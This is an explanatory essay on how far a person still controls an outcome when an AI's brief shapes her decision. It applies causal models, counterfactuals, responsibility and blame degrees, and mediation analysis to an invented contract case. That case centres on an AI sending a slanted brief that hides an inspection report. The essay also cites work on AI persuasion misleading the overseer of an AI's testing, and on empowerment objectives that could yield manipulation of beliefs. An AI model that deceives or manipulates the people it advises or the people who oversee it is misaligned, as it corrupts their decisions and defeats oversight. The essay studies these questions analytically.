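# Who controls an outcome when an AI acts through a person's decision

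## How an AI's influence can pass through a person's choice

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write summaries, forecasts and recommendations that people read before making decisions. Such a system can change an outcome without acting on the world directly, because the outcome depends on a person's decision, which depends in part on what the system wrote. Whether the person still controls the outcome, and in what sense, is a question for the theory of causation, the philosophy of action and the law.

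An invented example shows most of the difficulty. A company is considering a new equipment supplier, and an AI assistant writes a brief on the supplier for the manager who will decide. The brief is either plain (X=0) or slanted in the supplier's favour (X=1). The manager either signs the contract (H=1) or does not (H=0). The outcome Y is 1 if the company's works team installs the supplier's equipment and 0 if it does not. The works team also receives the brief, and a slanted copy makes the team slightly more eager, so it completes every signed order and occasionally installs the equipment on trial without a contract. The brief therefore has a small effect on the outcome that does not pass through the manager's decision.

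| Brief | Chance that the manager signs | Chance of installation if she signs | Chance of installation if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (X=0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slanted (X=1) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Installation depends largely on the manager's signature, whichever brief she has read. After the slanted brief, signing raises the chance of installation from 0.1 to 1.0. But the slant itself raises the chance that she signs from 0.2 to 0.9. The AI's defender can therefore argue that the manager was free to refuse, and she can answer that she probably would have refused without the slant.

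*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case in medicine. An AI proposes a treatment for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. What happens to the patient depends on the clinician's decision, which the clinician makes after seeing the AI's proposal.

### Variables, equations and arrows

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which fixes the variable's value from its causes and from chance. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign in these equations to an assignment in a programming language: the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, and never the other way round. The contract case needs two such equations, because the AI's choice of brief comes from outside the model:

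- H = 1 if u < 0.2 + 0.7X, and otherwise H = 0
- Y = 1 if v < 0.8H + 0.1X + 0.1XH, and otherwise Y = 0

The terms u and v are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of each other and of the brief. They represent everything the model leaves out. u covers the manager's budget, her mood that morning and what she has heard about the supplier elsewhere, while v covers the works team's other jobs and the state of the site. The manager signs after either brief if u is below 0.2, signs only after the slanted brief if u is between 0.2 and 0.9, and refuses after either brief if u is above 0.9. Putting the values of X and H into the second equation reproduces the four chances of installation in the table.

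A causal graph represents the same structure with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation it appears in. Here the arrows are X→H, H→Y and X→Y. Two routes lead from the brief to the installation. One passes through the manager's decision, which makes the decision a mediator, and the other passes through the works team alone. The graph shows which variables depend on which but, unlike the equations, not how strongly.

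What counts as a cause depends on the model. Someone who did not know about the works team's copy would leave out the arrow X→Y and conclude that the brief could have an effect only through the manager. Halpern considers this dependence a merit of the approach, because two people who agree on the definition of a cause can still disagree about which model fits the facts, and he thinks that is what they should argue about.

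### Setting a variable and observing it

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), it overrides that variable's own equation and leaves all the others unchanged. The intervention do(H=1) replaces the manager's equation with H = 1. This removes the arrow from X to H, while the works team responds to the brief and the contract as before.

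Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose that the AI sends each kind of brief half the time. Since slanted briefs produce more signatures, nine out of eleven signed contracts follow a slanted brief, and the works team installs the equipment after about 96 per cent of observed signatures. Under do(H=1), which sets the signature regardless of the brief, half of the contracts follow a slanted brief and the installation rate is 90 per cent. For contracts without a signature, the observed rate is about 1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under do(H=0). An auditor who compared signed with unsigned contracts would therefore estimate the signature's effect as 0.95, when it is 0.85. The extra 0.10 arises because the brief influences the manager and the works team in the same direction.

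Setting the brief gives the same probabilities as observing it, because no arrow points into X. After do(X=0), the chance of installation is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. After do(X=1), it is 0.9 × 1.0 plus 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91. The difference, 0.75, is the total effect of the slant. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn against using such a figure to assign accountability. In their sepsis case, an alternative treatment might appear much more beneficial only because it would have led the clinician to respond differently. The 0.75 in the contract case likewise combines the effects of the manager's and the works team's responses, which mediation formulas can separate.

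When the AI sends the slanted brief, it changes an input to the manager's decision but does not perform do(H=1). An intervention in the technical sense must override the variable's usual causes, though it need not involve a human being (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a suitably independent causal process, with no essential connection to human action). A forged signature would override those causes, because the company would have its contract whatever the manager thinks. The slanted brief leaves the manager's equation in force, so her budget and her doubts still affect her choice, and one manager in ten still refuses. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* calls a soft intervention, which influences a variable without breaking the arrows into it. A forgery and a slanted brief can produce identical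 contracts, but in the model they differ in whether the manager's own reasons had any part in the result.

### What would have happened otherwise

The figures so far describe what to expect from a brief or a signature. Disputes about control usually start later, when the equipment is already in place and someone wants to know who caused that outcome. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes questions about interventions, which typically concern future outcomes, from counterfactual questions, which concern how past events might have gone differently.

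Suppose that in one run the AI sent the slanted brief, the manager signed and the works team installed the equipment, and we want to know whether the team would have installed it if she had not signed. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the answer as the value Y takes when H = 0 replaces the manager's equation and all the background conditions stay as they were. Nobody observes those conditions, so he calculates a probability in three steps. He uses what happened to revise beliefs about the background conditions (abduction), replaces the equation (action), and then runs the altered model forward (prediction).

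In this run, the signature means that u was below 0.9. The installation gives no information about v, because it was certain after a slanted brief and a signature. If H is set to 0 and the brief is still slanted, the chance of installation is 0.1, so the probability that the signature made the difference is 0.9.

The brief stays slanted in this calculation, even though an observed refusal would have been a sign that the brief was plain. The philosopher David Lewis used the term "backtracking" for reasoning from a supposed event back to its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he excluded backtracking from judgements of causal dependence and held the past fixed until about the time of the supposed change.

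Now suppose that the brief had been plain. The manager's u was somewhere below 0.9, and in two cases out of nine it was also below 0.2, so that she would have signed anyway. The works team would then have installed the equipment with probability 0.8. Multiplying the two gives about 0.18, and so the probability that the slant made the difference is about 0.82. (The forward-looking figure for a plain brief was 0.16. It is a little lower because it includes the managers who refuse everything, and this manager's signature shows that she was not one of them.)

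According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, American civil law uses a "but for" definition of causation and requires proof that causation is more probable than not. Both probabilities are high enough that the manager's signature and the AI's slant would each meet that standard for the same installation.

The figure of 0.82 is correct only if no manager would sign after a plain brief but refuse after a slanted one. The equation for H relies on this assumption, but the table does not establish it. Such managers plausibly exist, since some readers distrust anything that resembles a sales pitch. Up to one manager in ten could be like this without changing any number in the table. If one in ten were, fewer of those who signed after the slanted brief would have signed after a plain one, and the probability that the slant made the difference would rise to about 0.91.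 The table alone therefore places that probability between 0.82 and 0.91.

More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* states that, in general, information about observations or interventions almost always leaves counterfactual questions underdetermined. The practical reason is that the same case cannot be observed both ways. Pearl notes that nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Likewise, a manager who has read one brief cannot judge the other without having seen the first. In the contract case, the range is narrow enough to matter little. But in the encyclopedia's example of a worker who developed lung cancer after exposure to asbestos, the probability that exposure made the difference could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

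### Causing, being responsible and controlling

The AI and the manager can both be causes of the same outcome. On Lewis's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, one event causally depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. The outcome depends in this way on both the slant (its chance is 0.91 with the slant and 0.16 without) and the signature (1.0 with and 0.1 without). Lewis also held that causation carries along a chain, so anything that causes the signature is also a cause of what the signature causes.

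But causation does not require this kind of dependence. Suppose the works team had decided to install the equipment itself if the manager refused. The equipment would then have been installed even if she had refused, but when she signs and the team carries out her order, her signature still causes the installation. Halpern-style definitions of actual causation handle such backups by holding them fixed in their actual state, here unused, and then varying the signature.

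Moral responsibility depends on conditions that these equations do not contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses two cases to distinguish it from causal responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without being the sort of agent whom others can properly hold to account, and an adult who flips a switch may cause an explosion that she had no reason to expect. The manager could be in the same position as the adult. If the equipment is faulty and the slanted brief hid the fault, she caused the installation of faulty equipment but may have a good excuse. A table of probabilities also can't establish whether the AI has the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

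In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to quantify part of this. As Halpern restates their measure, an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends directly on that event. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. When the result is 6–5, each of the six voters for the winner has a degree of 1. The degrees don't add up to a fixed total. In a version of the contract case where the works team would have acted only with both the signature and the slant, each has a degree of 1, so the measure cannot rank them.

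Their degree of blame does draw a distinction, because it averages responsibility over what the agent believed, or should have believed. If the manager reasonably thought that one such contract in twenty would lead to faulty equipment, her degree of blame for the fault is about 0.05. It is higher if a competent manager would have checked the brief and found the omission.

Control differs from both. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, imagines a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one. He succeeded by luck and could not do it again. For Shepherd, an agent's control is how often the agent would carry out a given intention across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 throws out of 100 has control of degree 0.11 with respect to that aim. Kearns, in a research poster, offers a related measure, which is how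 probable an agent's favourable attitudes make an outcome that they cause in the normal way.

By Shepherd's measure, the manager is firmly in control. Once she has read the slanted brief, she succeeds in 100 per cent of cases if she intends to have the equipment installed, and in 90 per cent if she intends to keep it out. After the plain brief, the rates are 80 and 100 per cent. But an AI could also do well, supposing that it can have aims in the relevant sense. If it aimed at installation, it could send the slanted brief and succeed in 91 per cent of cases. If it aimed to prevent installation, it could send the plain brief and succeed in 84 per cent. In a 2022 essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a writer who signs as tsvibt calls this kind of control "transmitted", meaning that one thing controls an outcome by controlling how a second thing controls it.

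Both parties can score so high because Shepherd measures success only across circumstances in which the agent already has the intention. The slant mostly affects which intention the manager forms, so it hardly changes her success rate. To say that the AI has taken control away from her, we need a condition beyond the success rate, for instance that the outcome should follow her own values.

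## Whether dependence on a person's choice amounts to control

A simpler argument for the manager's control does without success rates. It needs only counterfactual dependence, which means that the outcome would have been different had her choice been different:

1. An agent controls an outcome if the choices available to that agent make the difference to it.
2. The manager's choice makes the difference to whether the works team installs the equipment.
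3. So the manager controls whether the works team installs the equipment.

In the argument's favour, the manager made the final decision. The brief was only one of the documents she had, and one in ten managers who read it refuses. If being influenced by someone else were enough to remove control, a patient who follows her doctor's recommendation would lack it, and so would anyone who ever took advice. Suppose an engineer's honest report had raised the chance of a signature from 0.2 to 0.9 and encouraged the works team to the same extent. Every number in the table would be the same, so if those numbers show that the slanted brief took control away from the manager, they show that the honest report did too.

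The way we explain actions also counts in favour of treating this dependence as control. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) adopts Campbell's account of causal control, which requires that mental states, and nothing at the physical level, function as control variables for the outcomes of interest. The manager seems to qualify, since we explain her signature by what she believed and wanted, and she would have acted differently if her beliefs or wants had been different. But something else can set a control variable, just as a volume knob controls a radio's loudness whoever turns it. The manager's beliefs can therefore be the control variable for the installation even while the AI's brief changes them.

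### What the dependence test measures

Premise 2 is easy to check. Hold the brief fixed, set the manager's decision first to a signature and then to a refusal, and compare the chances of installation:

- After the plain brief: 0.8 − 0 = 0.8
- After the slanted brief: 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9

The premise is true in both cases. But if this difference measures her control, the slant gave her more control, which is odd because the slant is what she could object to.

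The increase comes from the works team, which completes every signed order after a slanted brief and only four in five after a plain one. The manager's response to the brief does not contribute to it, because setting H removes the arrow from X to H and every other influence on her decision. If the AI wrote a much more effective slanted brief, which 999 managers in 1,000 followed, the difference would still be 0.9.

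*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes "empowerment", a more elaborate measure from AI research that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could transmit to later states of the environment. In the contract case it also rises, from about 0.62 bits after the plain brief to 0.76 after the slanted one, because the formula assumes whatever mix of signing and refusing would transmit the most. If we use the manager's actual probabilities instead, the information falls from 0.49 to 0.39 bits, because her decision is more predictable after the slanted brief. This second calculation seems to fit this case better, but it would give zero for a manager who had studied the supplier for a year and was certain to sign, even though her certainty does not reduce her control.

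The same paper proposes a different measure of human power: the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) designs an objective for AI systems around this kind of power, and lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the behaviours that might emerge. An AI with this objective could therefore still mislead people.

Premise 1 also applies to the AI. If the AI chooses between briefs in the relevant sense, its choice changes the chance of installation by 0.75, so it controls the installation too. This is compatible with the manager being in control. To infer that the AI is *not* in control, one would need the further premise that only one party can control an outcome, which the argument does not support.

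*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) examines what it could mean for an AI to control a decision that a person formally makes. An algorithm gives a judge a recommendation, and the judge combines it with what he observes about the case. The algorithm has full control of the judge in that case if some recommendation would lead him to make the decision it is meant to obtain. If he would never impose a harsh sentence on a certain kind of defendant, no recommendation can produce one. If the briefs are treated as recommendations, the AI can obtain either decision from 70 managers in every 100 (those with u between 0.2 and 0.9), because they sign after the slanted brief and refuse after the plain one. The other 30 decide the same way whichever brief they read, yet all 100 pass the test in premise 1.

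### Whether refusal was available

The defender of the argument may reply that the 70 managers could still have refused. This reply depends on what "available" means in premise 1. On the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* calls the most prominent theory of its kind, a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. The manager meets this condition, since she only has to leave the contract unsigned to refuse. The encyclopedia also separates general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is on the service line with a racquet and ball. The manager has both kinds of ability to refuse, because she knows how to turn a supplier down and nothing prevents her from doing so.

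The conditional analysis doesn't account for a person who is unable to *try*. Someone with a severe phobia might pick up a spider if she tried, but be psychologically incapable of trying. The slanted brief doesn't make the manager unable to try, but it may leave her with no reason to, which the analysis also doesn't cover.

In an outline dated January 2001, Lewis proposed that a person is able to act if there are no obstacles to her doing so. An obstacle is a "robust preventer", something that would stop her and would still be there if things were slightly different. This test separates managers whom the conditional analysis treats alike. With u at 0.89, a slightly worse mood would have led the manager to refuse even after the slanted brief, so the slant was hardly a robust preventer. With u at 0.3, only a much larger change would have led her to refuse. But a manager with u at 0.1, who would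 have signed after either brief, is even further from refusing. It would be strange to call her own good opinion of the supplier an obstacle, so the test needs some way other than the value of u to tell obstacles from reasons.

The rarity of refusals alone doesn't settle whether a person has control either. An honest official may turn down every bribe she is offered, and we don't conclude that she has no control over whether she takes one. The contract case is suspicious because refusals fall from eight in ten to one in ten when the AI changes the brief. To account for this drop, we have to look at the arrow from X to H, which the dependence test removes.

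In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that its partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is a "decision" under EU data protection law when the score plays such a determining role. The bank could still have granted the loan, so the ruling is a useful precedent for the view that someone earlier in the process can decide even though someone else has the last word. The ruling is not a general theory of control, because the court was interpreting a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and wanted, in part, to avoid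 a gap in which the agency need not explain the score and the bank could not.

Causal models can include judgements about which alternatives count. Chockler and Halpern mention a version of their definition that considers only "allowable" settings of the variables, so that nobody can establish causation by appeal to an unreasonable possibility. If we took the slanted brief as given and excluded refusal as unreasonable, the manager's signature would have no alternative and would no longer be a cause of the installation. This is too abrupt, because a small change in how often managers refuse could move her from full cause to no cause, at a point that the modeller picks. Halpern later reviewed a refined definition that considers how normal or typical an alternative is, but it does not settle whether we should judge what is normal for this manager before or after the AI has written to her.

 

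*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of both setting goals and getting them. Premise 1, like Shepherd's success rates, covers only getting them, but the slant affects how a person sets them. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gives an example where this difference matters. A person who oversees the testing of an AI system may draw the wrong conclusion from the results because the AI persuaded her to. If the system's release depends entirely on her approval, then under premise 1 she controls the release, even though the testing has not served its purpose. The manipulation argument addresses whether a choice influenced in this way can still be under her control, and the law has its own rule about voluntary acts.

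### Degrees of responsibility and blame

If the AI and the manager can both control the outcome, we might try to measure how much of it is due to each. One possible measure is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. Holding a variable at its actual value does not count as a change, and an event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

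In a deterministic chain, the manager signs exactly when the brief is slanted, and the works team installs the equipment exactly when she signs. Suppose the brief was slanted and the equipment was installed. If the brief had been plain, the equipment would not have been installed, so k = 0 and the slant has a degree of 1. The same would be true if the manager had refused to sign, so her signature also has a degree of 1. If the brief had convinced an analyst, who convinced the manager, who convinced a director, all four links would have a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility, so the fact that the degrees don't divide a fixed total need not be a defect. But the measure can't be used to settle a dispute between the manager and the AI's developer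 over who bears more responsibility.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) weighs the parties against one another using the Shapley value, a rule that credits each player with what they add to a group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. If an outcome requires player 3 together with either player 1 or player 2, a degree of responsibility in the style of Chockler and Halpern is 1/2 for all three, because each belongs to a sufficient pair, even though player 3 belongs to both. The Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each. If an installation requires both the AI's slanted brief and the manager's signature, the AI and the manager get half each. The split would be the same if the brief had been honest, so this kind of division does not reflect whether one party misled the other.

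Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can account for what an agent believed before acting, because it averages the agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

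In one version of the faulty equipment example, the slanted brief left out an inspection report that described the fault. In the deterministic chain, the manager's signature has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the faulty installation, but her degree of blame is only 0.05 if she expected a fault in one such contract in twenty. If a competent manager would have asked for the report and then put the chance of a fault at 60 per cent, her degree of blame relative to what she should have believed is 0.6. After the breakdown she knows about the fault, and her degree of blame relative to that knowledge is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these three states of belief as relevant. The AI had the report. If its internal estimate of a 95 per cent chance of a fault counts as a belief, its degree of blame is 0.95, and its act has the same degree of responsibility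 as her signature.

Degree of blame therefore distinguishes the misled manager from the AI that misled her, but only if we assume that the AI has beliefs. It doesn't distinguish careless omission from deliberate concealment, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out. Nor does it help defend premise 1. The installation depends on the manager's signature to the same extent whether her degree of blame is 0.05 or 1. So if her ignorance reduces her control as well as her blame, dependence is not a measure of her control.

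### When a message changes the choice but not the outcome

Control cannot be traced along a chain of dependence in this way, because the installation can depend on the manager's choice, and her choice on the brief, without the installation depending on the brief. Suppose that the manager can refuse the equipment, buy it or lease it. After a plain brief she would have bought it, but the slanted brief praises the leasing terms, so she leases it. Her choice depends on the brief. The installation depends on her choice, since the works team would have installed nothing had she refused, but it does not depend on the brief, since the team installs the equipment whether she buys or leases it.

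Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses a case with the same structure. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left and sets off the bomb, which would have exploded without the bite. In another case, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, yet the boulder did not save his life. Something similar could happen at the manager's company. A slanted brief makes the works team ready to install the equipment without a contract, and the manager notices the slant and orders the team to stop. Her order depends on the slant and prevents the installation, but with a plain brief there would have been no installation to prevent.

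In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern gives two conditions that together guarantee that if a middle variable depends on the first and the last depends on the middle one, then the last depends on the first. The first variable must be able to produce every value of the middle one, and the middle variable must lie on every path from the first to the last. The leasing case violates the first condition, because neither brief would have led the manager to refuse. The stop order violates the second, because the works team had its own copy of the brief. The conditions are not necessary, however. The works team's copy violates the second condition in the original contract case too. The outcome there still depends on the slant whenever the slant changed the manager's decision and her decision changed the outcome, because the team never installs anything after a plain brief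 and a refusal.

Lewis defined causation as a chain of dependence, so he would say that the brief caused the installation in the leasing case. Hitchcock thinks this definition has no independent motivation, and that his own account keeps its benefits without the awkward conclusions. *Causes and Explanations* reports a compromise from the philosopher Ned Hall, who distinguishes causation as dependence from causation as production. Only production has to be transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. On that view, the slanted brief may have helped produce the installation without affecting whether it happened.

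Control depends on what difference an agent can make to the outcome. In the leasing case, the AI could determine whether the manager bought or leased the equipment, but neither of its briefs could have kept the equipment out. The manager could have kept it out by refusing. The dependence argument is most convincing here because the AI's influence over her choice gave it no influence over whether the works team installed the equipment.

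## Measuring how much of an AI's effect passes through a person's decision

In the original contract case, unlike the leasing case, the slant affects both the manager's decision and the outcome. To estimate how much of the slant's total effect of 0.75 passes through her decision, we have to separate her response from the works team's. Epidemiologists and psychologists do this with mediation analysis, a set of methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

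### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the definitions on which much of the later work builds. With the plain brief as the reference message, they come out as follows in the contract case:

- The **total effect** is the change in the chance of installation when the AI sends the slanted brief and everyone responds as they naturally would.
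- A **controlled direct effect** is the change when the AI sends the slanted brief but someone fixes the manager's decision in advance, at a signature or at a refusal.
- The **natural direct effect** is the change when the AI sends the slanted brief but each manager decides as she would have after the plain one.
- The **natural indirect effect** is the change when the works team still reads the plain brief but each manager decides as she would have after the slanted one.

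Let H(x) be the decision a manager would make given brief x, and let Y(x, h) be the outcome if the brief is x and the decision is h. E stands for the average over the background conditions.

- Total effect = E(Y(1, H(1))) − E(Y(0, H(0)))
- Controlled direct effect at h = E(Y(1, h)) − E(Y(0, h))
- Natural direct effect = E(Y(1, H(0))) − E(Y(0, H(0)))
- Natural indirect effect = E(Y(0, H(1))) − E(Y(0, H(0)))

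Pearl explains the difference between "controlled" and "natural" direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug. The drug helps her only if she also takes aspirin. If her doctor gives her the drug but keeps her off aspirin, as she would be without the drug, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If the doctor has her take one aspirin tablet a day with or without the drug, the drug helps, so its controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

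There is no controlled indirect effect. Fixing the manager's decision blocks the route through her, but fixing a variable can't block the direct arrow from the brief to the installation. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the amount of the slant's effect that would disappear if the company took the decision away from its managers. In the contract case, this is 0.55 if every manager must sign and 0.65 if every manager must refuse. But the subtraction doesn't measure mediation. Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that the result can be non-zero even when the message has no influence on anyone's decision. For example, if managers signed 20 per cent of the time after either brief, the total effect would be 0.12, and subtracting the controlled direct effect of 0.2 when every manager must sign would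 leave −0.08.

### The contract case worked out

The natural effects need the chance of installation in four situations, two of which never occur when everyone reads the same brief.

| Brief the works team reads | Managers decide as after the plain brief | Managers decide as after the slanted brief |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Slanted | 0.28 | 0.91 |

The 0.72 is the 0.9 chance of a signature multiplied by the 0.8 chance that the works team completes a signed order. The 0.28 is the sum of a 0.2 chance of a signature, which the eager team always acts on, and a 0.08 chance that the signature is refused and the team installs the equipment anyway (0.8 × 0.1).

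The natural direct effect is 0.28 − 0.16, or 0.12, and the natural indirect effect is 0.72 − 0.16, or 0.56. They add up to 0.68, and the remaining 0.07 of the total effect is the interaction. It arises because the slant makes the works team more likely to complete a signed order, so each extra signature has a larger effect when the team has also read the slanted brief.

The share of the total effect that passes through the manager is 75 per cent if the interaction is excluded (0.56 out of 0.75) and 84 per cent if it is included (0.63 out of 0.75). The larger figure also appears in Pearl's identity, in which the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from the slanted brief to the plain one. When the works team keeps the slanted brief and the managers go back to deciding as they did after the plain brief, the chance of installation falls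 from 0.91 to 0.28, a change of −0.63, and 0.12 − (−0.63) is 0.75. In a linear model, the indirect effect would be the same size in both directions and there would be no interaction to assign.

Readers of this literature have to check which version an author means. Miles calls the quantity that is 0.63 here the "natural indirect effect" and says this is common in the field. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define an indirect effect for each value of the treatment, so they would report both numbers.

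The equations for the contract case show where the difference comes from. In every 100 companies, the slant makes the difference to the installation in 75:

- In 49, it works only by winning the manager's signature.
- In 14, it needs both her signature and the works team's extra eagerness.
- In 7, either would have been enough.
- In 5, it works only through the works team.

The figure of 56 is the 49 plus the 7 companies where the signature would have been enough but wasn't needed. The figure of 63 is the 49 plus the 14 where the signature was needed but wasn't enough. The first, 0.56, is the effect the AI could have had by slanting only the manager's copy. The second, 0.63, applies when looking back at a slant that reached everybody, and is how much of its effect would have disappeared if the manager had read a plain copy. Disputes about control usually look back, so the corresponding figure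 of 84 per cent is probably the better one for them.

Percentages stop making sense when the routes have opposite effects. Suppose the works team distrusts sales talk, so it completes only half of the signed orders that follow a slanted brief, and it never installs the equipment without a signed order. The natural indirect effect is still 0.56, but the total effect falls to 0.29, so the "share" passing through the manager is 193 per cent. A small total effect is therefore not evidence that an AI has left people's decisions unchanged. If the team were even more suspicious, the total effect could be zero while the AI was changing the decisions of 70 managers in every 100.

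### Path-specific effects

Pearl treats direct and indirect effects as special cases of path-specific effects. To calculate one, he chooses which arrows may carry the change. In every equation, he then replaces the inputs that arrive along other arrows with the values they would have had under the reference message. For the route from the brief through the manager, this means setting X to 0 in the works team's equation, which leaves Y = 1 if v < 0.8H, while the manager's equation keeps the slanted brief. The result is again 0.56, and the calculation doesn't fix anyone's decision. Pearl describes it as deactivating paths, and argues that many practical questions have this form, such as whether a firm would gain by concealing a decision from a competitor. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced agent-specific effects, which select routes by whose later actions they pass through. Some AI researchers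 have built training objectives from path-specific effects.

When more people are involved, the definition can require one person to respond to both versions of the brief. Suppose that an analyst also reads the brief and then advises both the manager and the works team. To measure the effect that runs from the brief through the analyst and then the manager to the installation, the manager must hear the advice the analyst would give after reading the slanted brief, while the works team hears the advice the same analyst would give after reading the plain one. Statisticians call a variable in the analyst's position a "recanting witness", because the analyst has to give two different accounts at once. Pearl shows that data can't determine the size of such an effect, even if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables.

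### Which message to compare with

All these calculations need a reference message, and the definitions don't supply one. Miles describes the reference level as "possibly arbitrarily chosen". Suppose that without any brief the manager signs half the time, and that the works team completes four signed orders in five and never installs the equipment otherwise. Suppose also that a human consultant would have written her a mildly favourable brief, after which 70 per cent of managers would sign and the works team would behave in the same way. The AI's slanted brief then has three different effects:

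| Compared with | Total effect | Natural indirect effect | Share through the manager, without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain brief | 0.75 | 0.56 | 75% |
| No brief | 0.51 | 0.32 | 63% |
| The consultant's brief | 0.35 | 0.16 | 46% |

The AI wrote the same words in each row. Even the plain brief lowers the chance of installation by 0.24 compared with no brief, presumably because it contains facts that discourage managers.

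The measured effect of an AI's recommendation can depend on whether it is compared with another kind of advice or with none. In the experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments in difficult sepsis cases. Some saw a single treatment recommended by an AI, some saw several options to consider, and some saw options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. An expert panel's judgement was that 56.3 per cent of choices were optimal with a single recommendation, 42.9 per cent with options to avoid, and 47.1 per cent without advice. The single recommendation led to significantly better choices than options to avoid (p = 0.002), but its difference from no advice was not significant (p = 0.077).

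Comparing a brief with silence, where the AI sends nothing, is right for a company deciding whether to let an AI write to its managers at all. But it understates what a slanted brief does to a manager who was entitled to an honest one. The slanted brief adds 40 signatures in every 100 compared with silence, and 70 compared with the plain brief. The extra 30 come from managers whom accurate information would have dissuaded. Silence can also influence a manager, because one who expects a warning if anything is wrong will treat the lack of one as good news.

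Comparing the AI with another adviser is useful to a company choosing between them. But the comparison is a flawed standard for blame, because if the other adviser would have slanted the brief just as much, the AI's total and indirect effects are both zero even though the AI still misled the manager.

If the complaint is that a brief was slanted, the fairest comparison is with a plain brief, because the two differ only in the slant. Pearl gives a similar example about discrimination in hiring, quoting an American appeals court that asked whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". But someone has to decide what a plain brief contains. The company could leave less room for argument by agreeing on a template before anyone knows which supplier the template will favour.

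### What experiments can and cannot show

Suppose the company randomly assigns plain and slanted briefs to a large number of managers. It can then measure the slant's total effect and its effect on the decision. For each brief, it can also compare how often installation follows a signature with how often it follows a refusal. But the managers chose whether to sign, so the company can't assume that the signature explains the difference between those rates.

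The same four chances could come from companies where signatures have no effect, because the works team ignores contracts and both the team and the manager follow a regional director's preferences. Suppose 100 such companies are ranked by how much the director likes the supplier. After a plain brief, the managers in the top 20 sign and the works teams in the top 16 install the equipment. After a slanted brief, the managers sign and the works teams install in the top 90, and one works team among the other ten installs the equipment on trial. Randomising the brief would produce exactly the table for the contract case, and the usual formula would put the indirect effect at 0.56, although the true indirect effect is zero.

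Imai and colleagues set out an assumption that rules this out, which they call sequential ignorability. It has two parts. The first is that the message is as good as random, given what we know about people beforehand. The second is that, among people with the same known characteristics who received the same message, the decision is as good as random too. Under this assumption, the natural indirect effect is equal to a sum that uses only observable quantities:

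- Natural indirect effect = sum over h of P(Y=1 given X=0, H=h) × (P(H=h given X=1) − P(H=h given X=0))

In the contract case this is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) + 0 × (0.1 − 0.8), or 0.56. Randomising the brief guarantees the first part of the assumption. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that no experiment can guarantee the second part, even by randomisation, and recommends calculating how much the result would change if that part were false.

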